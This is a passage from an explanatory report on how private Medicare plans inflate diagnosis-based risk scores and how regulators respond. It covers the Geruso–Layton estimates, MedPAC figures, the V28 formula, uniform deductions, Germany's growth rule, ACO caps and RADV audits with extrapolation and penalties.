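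Insurers can also influence doctors directly. Some contracts give a group of doctors a share of the risk-adjusted payment, and the group's managers may then press doctors whose patients have low risk scores to raise them. Insurers can pre-fill a doctor's notes with the patient's diagnoses from earlier years. Electronic records don't seem to matter much by themselves. Geruso and Layton found no sign that coding was more intense in places where more doctors used them, though their estimate could have missed a small effect.

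In Geruso and Layton's economic model, an insurer spends on coding until another dollar would yield no more than a dollar in extra payment and value to members combined. Suppose a home visit costs $200, the patient values it at $50, and the diagnoses it yields bring in $300. The insurer makes the visit, although it costs $150 more than it is worth to the patient. Competition doesn't prevent this, since an insurer that makes such visits can charge lower premiums than one that doesn't, and a monopolist would make them too.

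### Telling coding from health

A plan may have high risk scores because it codes diagnoses intensively or because its members are sicker, and comparing average scores can't show which. In Geruso and Layton's data, private plans had lower average scores than traditional Medicare because healthier people joined them. An insurer could therefore inflate every member's score and still have a lower average than traditional Medicare.

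Geruso and Layton get round this by looking at everyone in a county together. Suppose a healthy woman whose score would be 0.6 in traditional Medicare moves to a private plan. The average in traditional Medicare rises because it has lost a healthy member, and the private plans' average changes as well. The county's average stays the same, because she still lives there and has the same illnesses. It changes only if her new insurer gives her a different score. If private plans add *ρ* to each member's score and their share of the county is *θ*, then:

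county average = average under traditional coding + *ρθ*

The slope of the county average against the private share is therefore *ρ*, regardless of who switches. With *ρ* = 0.064, increasing the private share from 20% to 30% raises the county average by 0.0064.

Geruso and Layton estimated the slope using data from 3,128 counties for 2006 to 2011. The private share of Medicare doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, after a new drug benefit made private plans more attractive. It grew much faster in some counties than in others. The regression compares each county with itself over time and removes changes common to all counties.

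The lag in the payment rules helps distinguish the effect of private coding from real changes in health. Someone who switches to a private plan in January carries a score based on the previous year's diagnoses in traditional Medicare, so private coding can't affect it until the following year. If private plans were growing where people were getting sicker, scores would probably rise at once. Geruso and Layton found almost no change in the year of the switch and a clear rise a year later. The rise implies that private plans gave their members risk scores 6.4% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Allowing for effects over two years raised the estimate to 8.7%. Some of that increase may reflect new 65-year-olds, who can wait two years for a score based on diagnoses.

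A real change in health of this size is hard to believe. It would be like 39% of everyone on Medicare in a county developing diabetes. Growth in private plans also showed no relation to death rates, to the part of the score that depends on age and sex, or to cancer cases counted by an independent registry. (The registry covers only about a quarter of older Americans.)

Geruso and Layton call the whole difference "upcoding", including the part that comes from correct diagnoses, so their figures measure coding intensity. The difference was larger where insurers had more control over doctors. It was about 7% in plans with looser networks of preferred doctors and about 10% in health maintenance organisations, which manage care more tightly. In plans owned by hospitals or doctors it was about 16%, against 6% for all the others. These plans have a lower *c* in the cost model because an insurer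 that employs the doctors can more easily get them to record more. Geruso and Layton concede that these plans might have higher scores for some unrelated reason. The difference did not vary significantly between for-profit and non-profit plans.

Geruso and Layton then checked the result on individuals in Massachusetts, following 10,337 people who joined a private Medicare plan at about 65 and 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare with supplementary insurance. Before 65, when both groups had ordinary commercial insurance, their risk scores moved in parallel. Afterwards, the private-plan group's scores rose 4.7% to 5.8% more on average, and the gap reached about 10% by the third year. Part of the gap arose because people in private plans became more likely to see a doctor. But their scores also rose faster when the comparison included only periods in which people received care. Scores rose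 more among the sick than among the healthy.

The Massachusetts figures are probably too low, because the insurance claims behind them leave out diagnoses added by chart review. They also cover only one state and people in their mid-sixties. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses and produce similar estimates, so together they are unusually good evidence that private plans code more intensively. The evidence is weaker for today, because the county data end in 2011 and the formula and the insurers have changed since.

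### The gap today

MedPAC estimates that risk scores in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects that the gap will fall to 10% in 2026, mainly because CMS has phased in a formula that pays for fewer diagnosis codes. After the 5.9% deduction, a gap of about 4% would remain, at a cost of $22 billion in 2026, compared with $28 billion in 2025.

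Coding intensity varies widely among insurers. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the deduction, so those plans lost more from the deduction than they had gained from coding. Eight insurers had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. Eight of the ten largest insurers exceeded the deduction by at least 5 percentage points. These differences affect which insurers win members, just as AI developers who find gaming easier have an advantage over their rivals. An insurer that codes heavily can pay for better dental or vision benefits and attract members from one that doesn't.

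MedPAC counts favourable selection separately from coding. Selection is favourable when people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. For example, two women might have the same diagnoses and the same score, but one dislikes going to the doctor. If she joins a private plan, Medicare overpays for her even though nobody has added a code. MedPAC puts the cost of selection at $57 billion in 2026, more than twice the cost of coding. Before either effect, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. The three figures add up to $76 billion in extra payments, or 14% more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare, and most of that would remain even if coding were perfectly uniform. Coding mattered more in 2023, when the two effects were about equal, at roughly 10% each.

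### How much of it is wrong

MedPAC lists both more thorough documentation and fraudulent submissions among the causes of intensive coding, and says that the available data often can't separate them. Its 14% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many diagnoses are false.

Many doctors would call coding "upcoding" only if it goes beyond a complete and accurate record. By that standard, traditional Medicare's records are the faulty ones. Geruso and Layton reply that completeness is hard to define. A patient's blood sugar may cross the threshold for diabetes several times in a year, and doctors may later move the threshold. More importantly, Medicare overpays a plan with complete records, as in the heart failure example, because the coefficients come from traditional Medicare's incomplete ones. Geruso and Layton accept that patients may benefit when their doctors know more about their conditions.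 In their model, though, the last diagnoses an insurer pursues cost more to find than they are worth to patients.

Insurers and others made a similar case when CMS proposed to ignore unlinked chart reviews. Most commenters opposed a ban without exceptions. They argued that some valid diagnoses can't be linked to a visit for technical reasons, that some services never produce a bill, and that small plans and very sick patients would lose the most. CMS answered that insurers must report every service, billed or not, and can still attach a chart review to that report. But it accepted that an insurer may be unable to link a new member's diagnoses to visits under a previous insurer, so it made the exception for people who switch insurers.

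The size of the gap is also open to dispute. MedPAC has to compare people who chose private plans with people who didn't, so it could mistake a real difference in health for a difference in coding. In March 2025 it projected that Medicare would pay 20% more for private-plan members that year than traditional Medicare would have spent on them, but a year later it lowered the figure to 17%, almost entirely because of a lower estimate for coding. Other official estimates have been smaller. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the coding gap at 5% to 7% in 2013, according to Geruso and Layton. CMS can deduct more than the legal minimum of 5.9% but has never done so.

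MedPAC defends its figures by pointing to the bids in which insurers state what they expect care to cost. Without any allowance for selection and coding, the 2026 bids would imply that private plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would on the same people. With MedPAC's allowances, the saving is 18%, which is much closer to the 12% to 16% found in three recent studies. However, two of those studies used small, unrepresentative samples, and the third left out some kinds of spending. The comparison also tests selection and coding together, so MedPAC could have the total right but the division between them wrong.

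Geruso and Layton's results give MedPAC's coding estimate some independent support. Using a county method that isn't biased by who chooses which plan, they found a gap of 6% to 9% within two years of members joining. In Massachusetts the gap was still growing in the third year. An average of 10% to 14% across the programme is plausible because many members have been enrolled for longer.

CMS's forecasts suggest that the gap would widen again if the formula stayed the same. CMS expects risk scores in private plans to rise by 2.5% in 2027 because of coding and changes in the population, while its normalisation factor is based on growth of about 1.6% a year in traditional Medicare. At those rates, the 1.53% that CMS saves by ignoring unlinked chart reviews would offset less than two years of growth in the gap.

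## How regulators deduct for inflated scores and rewrite the formula

CMS can't check every diagnosis of 35 million people against their medical records, so it corrects most score inflation with rules that apply to every private plan. It cuts all the plans' risk scores by a fixed percentage, pays less for diagnoses that insurers record too freely, and ignores diagnoses from sources it distrusts.

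### One deduction for every plan

Congress has required a deduction since 2010. According to MedPAC, CMS took 3.41% off private plans' scores each year until 2013. A legal minimum of about 4.9% took effect in 2014 and rose to 5.9% by 2018, and CMS has never deducted more than 5.9%.

The deduction multiplies every score by 0.941, regardless of how the insurer codes. The table shows the effect on three plans whose members would each average a score of 1 in traditional Medicare. The last column uses a 9.3% deduction, which MedPAC says would offset average coding intensity in 2026.

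| Plan's coding intensity | Score after 5.9% deduction | Score after 9.3% deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 1.035 | 0.998 |
| 20% | 1.129 | 1.088 |

Under the current deduction, a plan breaks even if it codes about 6.3% high. If the correct payment is $12,000 a year per member, a plan that codes 20% high receives about $1,550 too much, and one that codes 2% high receives about $480 too little. A larger deduction corrects the average payment, but it underpays the second plan even more and still overpays the first.

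Coding by real insurers varies at least as widely, with eight of them more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024. About half of all insurers lost from the deduction that year, but they were mostly small and together had only 16% of members. MedPAC estimates that, even after the deduction, coding will have added $233 billion to payments between 2007 and 2026, including a projected $22 billion in 2026.

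The deduction also does little to discourage coding. A diagnosis that would add $6,000 to a plan's payment still adds about $5,650, so an insurer has almost as much reason to look for it. In the cost model described earlier, cutting every weight by 5.9% reduces inflation by the same proportion, for example from 10% to 9.4%.

Competition adds to the pressure. MedPAC gives an example of plans that each spend $900 a month per member on care. A plan with an average risk score of 0.97 gets $15 a month per member to spend on extra benefits. If it raises its score to 1.03 through coding, it gets $52. If it stays at 0.97 but earns the top quality rating, it gets $49, slightly less than it would get through coding.

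Several organisations asked CMS to set higher deductions for insurers that code more. Such tiers would be fairer on average but would create new thresholds to game. If CMS deducted 4% from plans whose coding raised their scores by up to 10%, and 12% from the rest, a plan that moved from just below the line to just above it would lose about 8% of its payment. CMS would also have to measure each insurer's coding separately. MedPAC's method assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status are equally ill on average. That is reasonable for millions of people but not for a plan that specialises in diabetes, and MedPAC excludes plans for people with particular chronic conditions from its comparison of insurers.

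CMS rejected both a higher deduction and a tiered one, calling the uniform minimum "sufficient". One commenter asked CMS to discuss the method behind its yearly analysis, but CMS promised further engagement without describing the method. Outsiders therefore can't tell why CMS's conclusion differs from MedPAC's. Other commenters feared that a higher deduction would overcorrect, because recent research shows the coding gap narrowing under the new payment formula.

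### Paying less for the diagnoses that insurers over-record

That formula, known as V28, replaced its predecessor gradually, determining a third of each risk score in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and the whole score in 2026. CMS follows a rule, quoted by the coding-services company Advantmed, that diagnoses open to a lot of discretion should not raise predicted costs. CMS had already removed some over-recorded diagnoses between 2014 and 2016, a change that MedPAC estimates cut coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points.

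V28 dropped three payment categories, according to *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery: malnutrition, angina (except unstable angina) and a form of narrowed leg arteries. The private plans that coded most intensively had recorded angina 2.5 times as often as it appeared among similar people in traditional Medicare. A guide from the insurer GuideWell shows that mild recurrent depression and hardening of the aorta also stopped counting toward payment.

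CMS also gave all three diabetes categories the same weight, and did the same for a group of heart failure categories. Private plans had recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare but diabetes with complications far more often, which suggests that some insurers were recording cases as more severe than they were. With equal weights, insurers are no longer paid more for moving a case to a more severe category within the group.

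Equal weights make the formula less precise, though. Suppose mild diabetes adds $1,000 to a patient's yearly cost and severe diabetes adds $3,000. If the two are equally common, CMS pays $2,000 for either under a single weight. Insurers then gain nothing by exaggerating severity, but they lose $1,000 on every severely ill patient, so they would rather enroll the mild cases. Before CMS adopted V28, cardiologists warned it of unintended consequences for patients with diabetes, heart failure, angina and narrowed leg arteries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Finalizes 2024 Medicare Advantage Rates and Policies* (2023).

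The number of codes that changed is a poor measure of how much gaming V28 prevents. CMS removed 2,236 diagnosis codes from payment and added 209, leaving 7,770. But *CMS releases 2024 Medicare Advantage, Part D Rate fact sheet*, an article from ACDIS, an association of medical documentation specialists, attributes about 97% of the removals to CMS's move to a newer diagnosis coding system.

The effect on scores was nevertheless large. MedPAC estimates that coding intensity in 2024 would have been about 18% under the old formula and 9% under V28. CMS phased V28 in by thirds from 2024 to 2026, so dividing this 8.8-point difference by three gives 2.9 points a year. MedPAC has yet to observe the effect in the second and third years.

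Insurers may also learn to code for the new formula. MedPAC had expected some to adapt in the first year but found no sign that they had, since the difference between the formulas was larger than it had projected. But insurers had little time to adapt, because 2024 payments depended on 2023 diagnoses and CMS did not make V28 final until 31 March 2023. When CMS phased in the earlier rewrite, coding intensity rose faster than usual between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC's projection of 10% for 2026 assumes underlying growth of 0.7 points a year. With the 1.6 points it assumed a year earlier, the projection would be about 12%. *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, from Georgetown's health-insurance research centre CHIR, also warns that the projected decline is not guaranteed.

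An insurer that recorded angina only in patients who had it lost the payment too. MedPAC's comparison of the two formulas shows how the losses fell in 2024:

| Insurer's coding intensity under the old formula | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| −10% to 0% | −1.6 |
| 0% to 5% | −7.9 |
| 5% to 10% | −5.0 |
| 10% to 15% | −5.5 |
| 15% to 20% | −8.5 |
| 20% to 25% | −11.5 |
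| Over 25% | −23.3 |

V28 lowered scores most for the heaviest coders, and MedPAC concludes that it made the system fairer. But insurers whose scores had been up to 5% above traditional Medicare, which cover about 9% of members, lost more than those that had been 10% to 15% above. If an insurer in the first group went from 3% above traditional Medicare to 4.9% below it, the 5.9% deduction would then leave its scores 10.5% below. Three insurers with similar coding intensity under the old formula, between 14.5% and 14.9%, also ended up far apart under V28, at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8%.

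Members have not lost extra benefits overall, at least by one measure. Insurers lowered their bids, and the money available for these benefits reached a record $222 a month per member in 2026.

### Excluding chart reviews with no recorded visit

CMS's exclusion of unlinked chart reviews, which starts in 2027, will mainly affect insurers that use such reviews. In Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments*, a researcher said that United, Cigna and Humana use chart reviews heavily, while most smaller insurers hardly use them. This is hard to reconcile with the objection that small plans would suffer most.

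CMS estimated that the exclusion would lower payments by 1.53% with the exception for members who switch insurers and by 1.78% without it. The exception is therefore worth a little over $1 billion a year to insurers.

Insurers may keep some of the rest. One commenter warned CMS that insurers could still link the same diagnoses to visits, and they have until at least 31 January 2028 to submit data for 2027 payments. CMS replied that it wasn't aiming for any particular effect on scores and wanted to know which service had produced each diagnosis. If insurers do link the records, CMS will have a visit to check. It most wants to exclude the diagnoses that insurers can't link because no visit took place.

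Much larger sums depend on sources that CMS still accepts. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in chart reviews, linked or unlinked, brought insurers $24 billion in 2023, and that diagnoses found only in health assessments brought in $15 billion. After allowing for overlap, the two came to $34 billion and explained about half of all coding intensity. MedPAC recommended in 2016 that CMS stop counting diagnoses from health assessments, and it says excluding all chart reviews would be consistent with that. Some commenters wanted CMS to restrict only assessments made in members' homes. These account for about a fifth of the assessment money, or $3 billion, while most of it comes from yearly check-ups.

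### The update that CMS postponed

CMS had proposed another correction for 2027 that would keep V28's categories but recalculate their weights from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs, replacing data from 2018 and 2019. The new weights would have lowered private plans' scores by about 4% before normalisation. CMS found that the main reason was more intensive coding in traditional Medicare.

The earlier heart failure example shows why more coding in traditional Medicare lowers the weights. A diagnosis was worth almost $5,000 because doctors there recorded only the 60 severe cases. If they also record the 40 mild cases, which cost an extra $1,000 each, the average extra cost falls to $3,400. A private plan that records all 100 cases then receives $340,000 for them, which equals their extra cost. Updating the weights therefore removes some overpayment without anyone deciding which diagnoses are suspicious.

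Many commenters opposed the change or asked for a delay. Some argued that a surge in spending on skin substitutes, products for covering wounds, had distorted the new weights. CMS tested this by recalculating the weights with skin-substitute prices cut by 90%. The weight for skin conditions then rose by 9.5% instead of 42.9%, so the surge had distorted the weights for some conditions. But private plans' average score changed by only 0.1%, so the surge had almost no effect on total payments.

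CMS postponed the update anyway to give insurers time to adjust to V28, though it conceded that weights become less accurate as they age. The postponement and a small change in normalisation left payments about 2.2 percentage points higher than under the proposal. That is roughly $12 billion, more than CMS expects to save by excluding unlinked chart reviews.

### Germany's rule against suspicious growth

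Germany's public health insurance funds also receive money according to their members' diagnoses. Since the 2021 settlement, the Federal Office for Social Security has stopped paying for groups of conditions that grow unusually fast, under a rule that a Bundestag paper calls the "manipulation brake". Drösler, Greiner and colleagues (2024) evaluated the rule's first year for the government in *Gutachten zu den Wirkungen des Ausschlusses von Risikogruppen im Risikostrukturausgleich*.

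The office measures how much each group has grown over several years. A group becomes a candidate for exclusion if it has grown more than 1.5 times as fast as the average. Groups that cover less than 0.05% of insured time, or about 37,000 people for a year, are exempt, because a few extra cases could make them look suspicious. The funds' national association can veto an exclusion if it shows that the growth has a medical or diagnostic cause. The office then drops the groups that are still candidates from the final settlement and redistributes their money by age, sex and region.

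In the 2021 settlement this moved about €3.3 billion, or nearly 1.5% of all payments. Payments became less accurate for individuals and for groups of patients, and funds with sicker members tended to lose. Drösler and colleagues warn that funds could start avoiding people with chronic conditions that the office has excluded repeatedly.

Drösler and colleagues reached no clear conclusion on whether the rule reduces manipulation. It makes coding campaigns riskier, because a fund can't be sure that the diagnoses it collects will count. But honest funds face the same uncertainty when they set their budgets and premiums. Germany had also adopted other measures against manipulation, so their effects are hard to separate. It was also unclear how much manipulation remained. If funds were adding many mild cases to a group, its average cost should fall as it grows, but the researchers found no systematic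 link between growth in cases and changes in cost.

Some details worked badly. During the pandemic the average growth rate turned negative, and so did the threshold. If the average is −1%, the threshold is −1.5%, and a group that has shrunk by 1.2% counts as growing suspiciously fast. The exemption for small groups protected 38% of all groups, which Drösler and colleagues consider too many. The veto requires funds to agree on a reason, but a fund that profits from an exclusion can block agreement. The health ministry also barred the association from citing indirect effects of the pandemic.

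### Caps on growth in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare also creates an incentive to record more diagnoses. Doctors and hospitals can form accountable care organisations (ACOs), which share in the savings if their patients cost less than a target. The target is higher for sicker patients, so recording extra diagnoses can make an ACO appear to save money.

CMS limits how much growth in an ACO's risk score counts. According to a guide from the health-services company Optum, the ceiling is the change in patients' demographic risk plus 3%. If an ACO starts at 1.00 and its patients' age and other demographics add 1%, CMS will count a score of up to 1.04. If the ACO reports 1.10, CMS still uses 1.04, so diagnoses beyond the ceiling earn nothing. This is a much stronger deterrent than a 5.9% deduction, but only for an ACO that has reached the ceiling. An ACO below it gets full credit for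 every diagnosis, and Optum warns that incomplete coding leaves permitted growth "untapped".

An earlier programme called Direct Contracting let scores grow by 3% every year, which could add up to 16% over five years. Its successor, ACO REACH, limits total growth since the starting year to 3%, according to *Why Understanding Risk Scoring in the ACO REACH Model is Critical*, by the health-data company CareJourney. It limits falls to 3% as well. But an ACO that coded heavily before the starting year keeps that advantage, and one whose patients become 6% sicker for reasons unrelated to demographics gets credit for only half of the increase.

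ACOs still code less intensively than private plans, and MedPAC expects this to continue. The cap may be one reason, but ACOs also lack chart reviews and some of the insurers' other tools. Scores have kept rising despite the caps. Average scores in traditional Medicare grew by about 1.8% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with around 1% before the pandemic. CMS attributes the more intensive coding there partly to the growth of payment schemes that reward savings.

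### Finding a comparison that nobody games

A uniform deduction works well if everyone inflates by about the same amount and the regulator knows how much. To rewrite a formula, the regulator has to know which features the scored parties inflate and have other features that can replace the lost information. Excluding a source requires records of where each feature came from, and a growth cap requires a starting score that isn't inflated. All of this is easier with a comparison group that has no reason to inflate. Medicare has had such a group, the patients in traditional Medicare. In Germany every public fund works under the same formula, so the authorities have to infer manipulation from growth, which can have many other causes.

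Traditional Medicare is becoming a less reliable comparison group because it is shrinking, with 55% of eligible people now in private plans, and because ACOs have given its doctors a reason to record more diagnoses. If private plans' scores are 10% above traditional Medicare's, and extra coding then raises traditional Medicare's scores by 5%, the measured gap falls to under 5% even though private plans have changed nothing. This distorts private plans' payments less than the change in the gap might suggest, because Medicare aims to pay them what the same patients would cost in traditional Medicare, and normalisation offsets the general rise in scores there. But the extra coding makes risk scores a worse guide to how ill people are, and it can inflate the ACOs' own targets.

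Medicare could instead calculate the weights from private plans' own diagnoses and costs. The law requires the minimum deduction only until Medicare does this. The weights would then reflect how private plans code on average, but insurers that code more than average would still gain at the expense of the rest.

Regulators can also compare recorded diagnoses with a measurement that doesn't affect payment. Kronick and colleagues (2025), cited by MedPAC, found that private plans' payment records listed obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare's, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues (2025), also cited by MedPAC, used laboratory results and medical records instead, and found that neither obesity nor chronic kidney disease was more common in private plans. Diabetes was, however, so a regulator who treated every difference in recorded diagnoses as inflation would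 sometimes cut payments for real illness.

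## How regulators audit reported scores

An audit compares the diagnoses an insurer reported with the patients' medical records. Unlike a uniform deduction, which cuts every plan's payments, an audit takes money back only where the records don't support a diagnosis. CMS calls its audits risk adjustment data validation, or RADV. The Inspector General of the US health department, who works independently of CMS, carries out similar audits and recommends repayments.

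### The steps of an audit

CMS first chooses which contracts to audit. One contract with an insurer can cover several plans. For years CMS audited about 60 contracts a year, but in May 2025 it announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts for every payment year.

CMS then draws a random sample of members whose diagnoses raised the insurer's payment. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), CMS planned to increase the sample to 200 members per contract. The insurer must send medical records that support each diagnosis it was paid for. A record counts only if it comes from a face-to-face visit, in the right year, with an acceptable kind of provider. CMS also planned to accept fewer records and shorten the deadlines, which would make it harder for an insurer to prove a genuine but poorly documented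 diagnosis.

Trained coders then check whether the records document the condition. They don't examine the patient. Suppose the sample includes the 74-year-old man from the earlier example, and his records support the diagnoses of diabetes and a heart attack but not heart failure. Medicare has overpaid his plan by about $6,200 for the year.

The error rate is the share of sampled diagnoses that the records don't support. The repayment depends on how much the unsupported codes cost Medicare, and a heart failure code costs more than a code for a minor condition. Auditors add up the overpayments in the sample and subtract any underpayments they find. The insurer can appeal both the coders' findings and the calculation.

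### From the sample to the contract

How much an insurer repays depends mostly on whether CMS extrapolates from the errors in its sample to the whole contract. Suppose a contract covers 50,000 members, and 10% of them have an unsupported diagnosis worth $5,000. The insurer has been overpaid $25 million. If CMS audits 200 members, it might find about 20 of these diagnoses, worth $100,000. Collecting only that amount would recover 0.4% of the overpayment. If CMS extrapolates, it multiplies the average error of $500 per member by 50,000 and gets the full $25 million.

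A different sample of 200 might have contained 14 or 26 such members, so the estimate is uncertain. The Inspector General's auditors usually ask for repayment of the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, to avoid overcharging an insurer because of an unlucky sample. In the example, that is about $16.3 million, or 65% of the true overpayment. With a sample of 50 members and the same error rate, it would be about $7.6 million. Larger samples therefore raise the expected repayment even if insurers make no more errors.

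Extrapolating from a sample can greatly increase the amount a regulator recovers. Commins (2022) reported in *HHS-OIG says Humana's MA Plan Overcharged $34.4M* that the Inspector General checked 270 diagnosis codes that the HumanaChoice plan had submitted for 2016 and 2017. The records did not support 207 of them, which had led to $574,430 in overpayments. From this sample, the auditors estimated that the plan owed $34.4 million, about 60 times as much. But under a rule that CMS adopted in 2023, it would collect only the overpayments found in the sample for years before 2018, which for this plan is the $574,430.

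### When gaming still pays

Suppose unsupported diagnoses bring an insurer a gain of *G*. CMS audits the contract with probability *p*, and an audit detects a share *d* of the gain. For each dollar detected, the insurer pays *k* dollars, including the repayment itself. On average, the insurer keeps:

*G* − *pdkG* = *G*(1 − *pdk*)

Gaming is profitable unless the penalty is more than 1/(*pd*) times the amount detected, where *p* is the probability of an audit and *d* is the share of the gain that an audit detects. If CMS audits one contract in ten and detects half of the gain, the penalty has to exceed 20 times the amount detected.

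The table applies this condition to the invented contract. It assumes that the coders miss nothing and that CMS, when it extrapolates, charges the lower end of the confidence interval. The 11% is roughly the old rate of 60 contracts out of 550.

| Contracts audited | Basis for repayment | Share of gain detected, on average (*pd*) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the amount detected |
|---|---|---|---|
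| 11% | Sample only | 0.04% | about 2,300 |
| 11% | Extrapolation | 7% | 14 |
| All | Sample only | 0.4% | 250 |
| All | Extrapolation | 65% | 1.5 |

Extrapolation and frequent audits each achieve little without the other, even if CMS audits every contract. Even with both, repayment alone isn't enough, because *k* is then 1 and *pd* can't exceed 1, so an insurer that only has to return what the auditors find will, at worst, break even.

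Repayment can reduce gaming without stopping it. In the cost model described earlier, the insurer's reward for each unsupported diagnosis is multiplied by 1 − *pdk*, and inflation falls in proportion. Auditing 11% of contracts with extrapolation would cut this kind of inflation by about 7%, only slightly more than the 5.9% deduction does. Auditing all of them would cut it by 65%. Delay weakens the effect. If an insurer returns a 2018 payment in 2026 without interest, and money earns 5% a year, the repayment costs it only about 68 cents on the dollar.

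The False Claims Act allows heavier penalties, letting the government claim three times its losses. With *k* at 3, gaming stops being profitable once *pd* exceeds a third. But the government has to show that the insurer knew its claims were false or was reckless about whether they were true, which is much harder than showing that a record is missing. This requirement also protects honest insurers, who would otherwise face large automatic penalties for mistakes in doctors' notes.

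### What auditors find

The Inspector General's audits regularly find large overpayments. In September 2026 the office published audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, plans owned by the two largest private Medicare insurers. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the two plans together overcharged Medicare by almost $180 million over two years. Smaller insurers are also overpaid, though by less. According to *OIG audit*, an article from the health-insurance trade group RISE, a March 2026 audit estimated that Gateway Health Plan in Pittsburgh was overpaid by at least $4.3 million for 2018 and 2019.

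The auditors concentrate on codes they already suspect, so these audits don't show the share of all diagnoses that are wrong. For example, the 270 HumanaChoice codes came from nine high-risk groups, so their 77% error rate doesn't represent the whole plan.

Acute stroke is one of the suspect diagnoses. Patients with a new stroke normally go to hospital, so if only a doctor's office reports one, the stroke more likely happened in the past. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*, from an association of non-profit care providers for older people, describes a May 2026 report on such cases. The Inspector General sampled 97 patients for whom a doctor had recorded an acute stroke but no hospital had done so in the same year. The records supported none of the 97 diagnoses. If the sample was random, very probably less than about 3% of all such diagnoses are valid. The office estimated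 potential overpayments of $462 million for 2021. CMS could find these cases by computer before it pays, because it only has to compare two sets of data and nobody has to read a patient's notes.

UnitedHealth has published a much more favourable result. Becker's reports in *UnitedHealth* that the consulting firm FTI found medical records supported 97% of the diagnoses it reviewed from the company's home visits. FTI couldn't confirm 17 diagnoses from the visit records alone, but accepted 12 of them after UnitedHealth searched the patients' wider care history. UnitedHealth paid for the review, so its result calls for caution. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't contradict the Inspector General's findings, because the Inspector General's auditors chose diagnoses that were likely to be wrong.

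Auditors also learn little about coding intensity from a high rate of supported diagnoses. When a nurse visits a patient at home and writes down a diagnosis, the visit record will usually support it, even if doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded the condition. Because audits catch upcoding only when the records don't support a diagnosis, they miss inflation from diagnoses that are true.

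Auditors can also miss false diagnoses if someone changes the records. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer whose members mostly see its own doctors, agreed to pay $556 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The US Justice Department had alleged that Kaiser pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits, often months later, including conditions that had played no part in the visit. The settlement left these allegations unproved, but if they were true, an auditor who read only the finished records might have accepted many of the diagnoses. The case began with whistleblowers, who could describe how the entries were made.

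### Errors in traditional Medicare's records

Insurers object that CMS holds their diagnoses to a stricter standard than the data behind the payment formula. The formula's weights come from diagnoses in traditional Medicare, which CMS never checked against medical records in the same way. If some of those diagnoses are unsupported, the weights are too low for patients who really have the condition.

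Suppose traditional Medicare's data list 100 people with heart failure. Ninety have it and cost an extra $5,000 each, while the other ten were listed by mistake and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost is $4,500, which becomes the payment for each heart failure diagnosis. The table shows two private plans. Each has 90 real cases, so each should receive $450,000.

| | Plan with 10 unsupported diagnoses | Plan with 30 unsupported diagnoses |
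|---|---|---|
| Payment before audit | $450,000 | $540,000 |
| True overpayment | $0 | $90,000 |
| Repayment if CMS rejects every unsupported diagnosis | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Payment after audit | $405,000 | $405,000 |

The first plan makes errors at the same rate as traditional Medicare and receives the right amount in total, but the audit requires it to repay $45,000. The second plan was overpaid, but it must repay $45,000 too much. In 2012 CMS promised to correct for this with a fee-for-service adjuster (traditional Medicare pays a fee for each service). The adjuster would have subtracted the effect of traditional Medicare's own errors from the repayment, so the first plan would have owed nothing and the second $90,000.

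The arithmetic is correct but covers only one kind of error. Traditional Medicare's records also omit many real diagnoses, which, as explained earlier, can lead Medicare to overpay for mild cases. An offset for unsupported diagnoses alone would correct an error that hurts insurers while letting them keep benefiting from the omissions. In 2018 CMS proposed dropping the adjuster, citing its own study, which found that errors in traditional Medicare's data did not systematically bias payments to private plans. Insurers disputed the study.

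### The 2023 rule and the 2026 proposal

CMS dropped the adjuster in its 2023 final rule and decided to extrapolate for payment years from 2018 onwards. It no longer relied on the study, and argued instead that the law didn't require an offset. The law does require "actuarial equivalence", roughly that payments to private plans match what the same members would be expected to cost in traditional Medicare. CMS argued that this requirement doesn't apply to audits.

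Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. Under US law, a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the public can comment on the reasons for it. Chief Judge O'Connor held that CMS had failed this test by replacing its statistical argument with a legal one. The government argued that the mistake was harmless, because its reading of the law was right and comments would have changed nothing. The judge disagreed, partly because insurers had operated under the old policy from 2018 to 2023 and could now face large, unexpected bills.

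The ruling didn't settle whether CMS must offer an offset. Crowell & Moring notes that the court also left open whether CMS had adequately explained its policy change and whether it could apply the new policy back to 2018. The firm expected audits for years before 2018 to continue, but thought CMS might have to suspend those for later years. It also suggested that insurers could use the court's reasoning to challenge other changes CMS had announced, such as auditing every contract and using AI in audits without explaining how.

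The government appealed in November 2025. The case was still before the appeals court in May 2026, when the insurers' trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), and others filed a brief supporting Humana. They argue that the public never had a chance to comment on CMS's legal position and that leaving out the adjuster violates sound actuarial practice.

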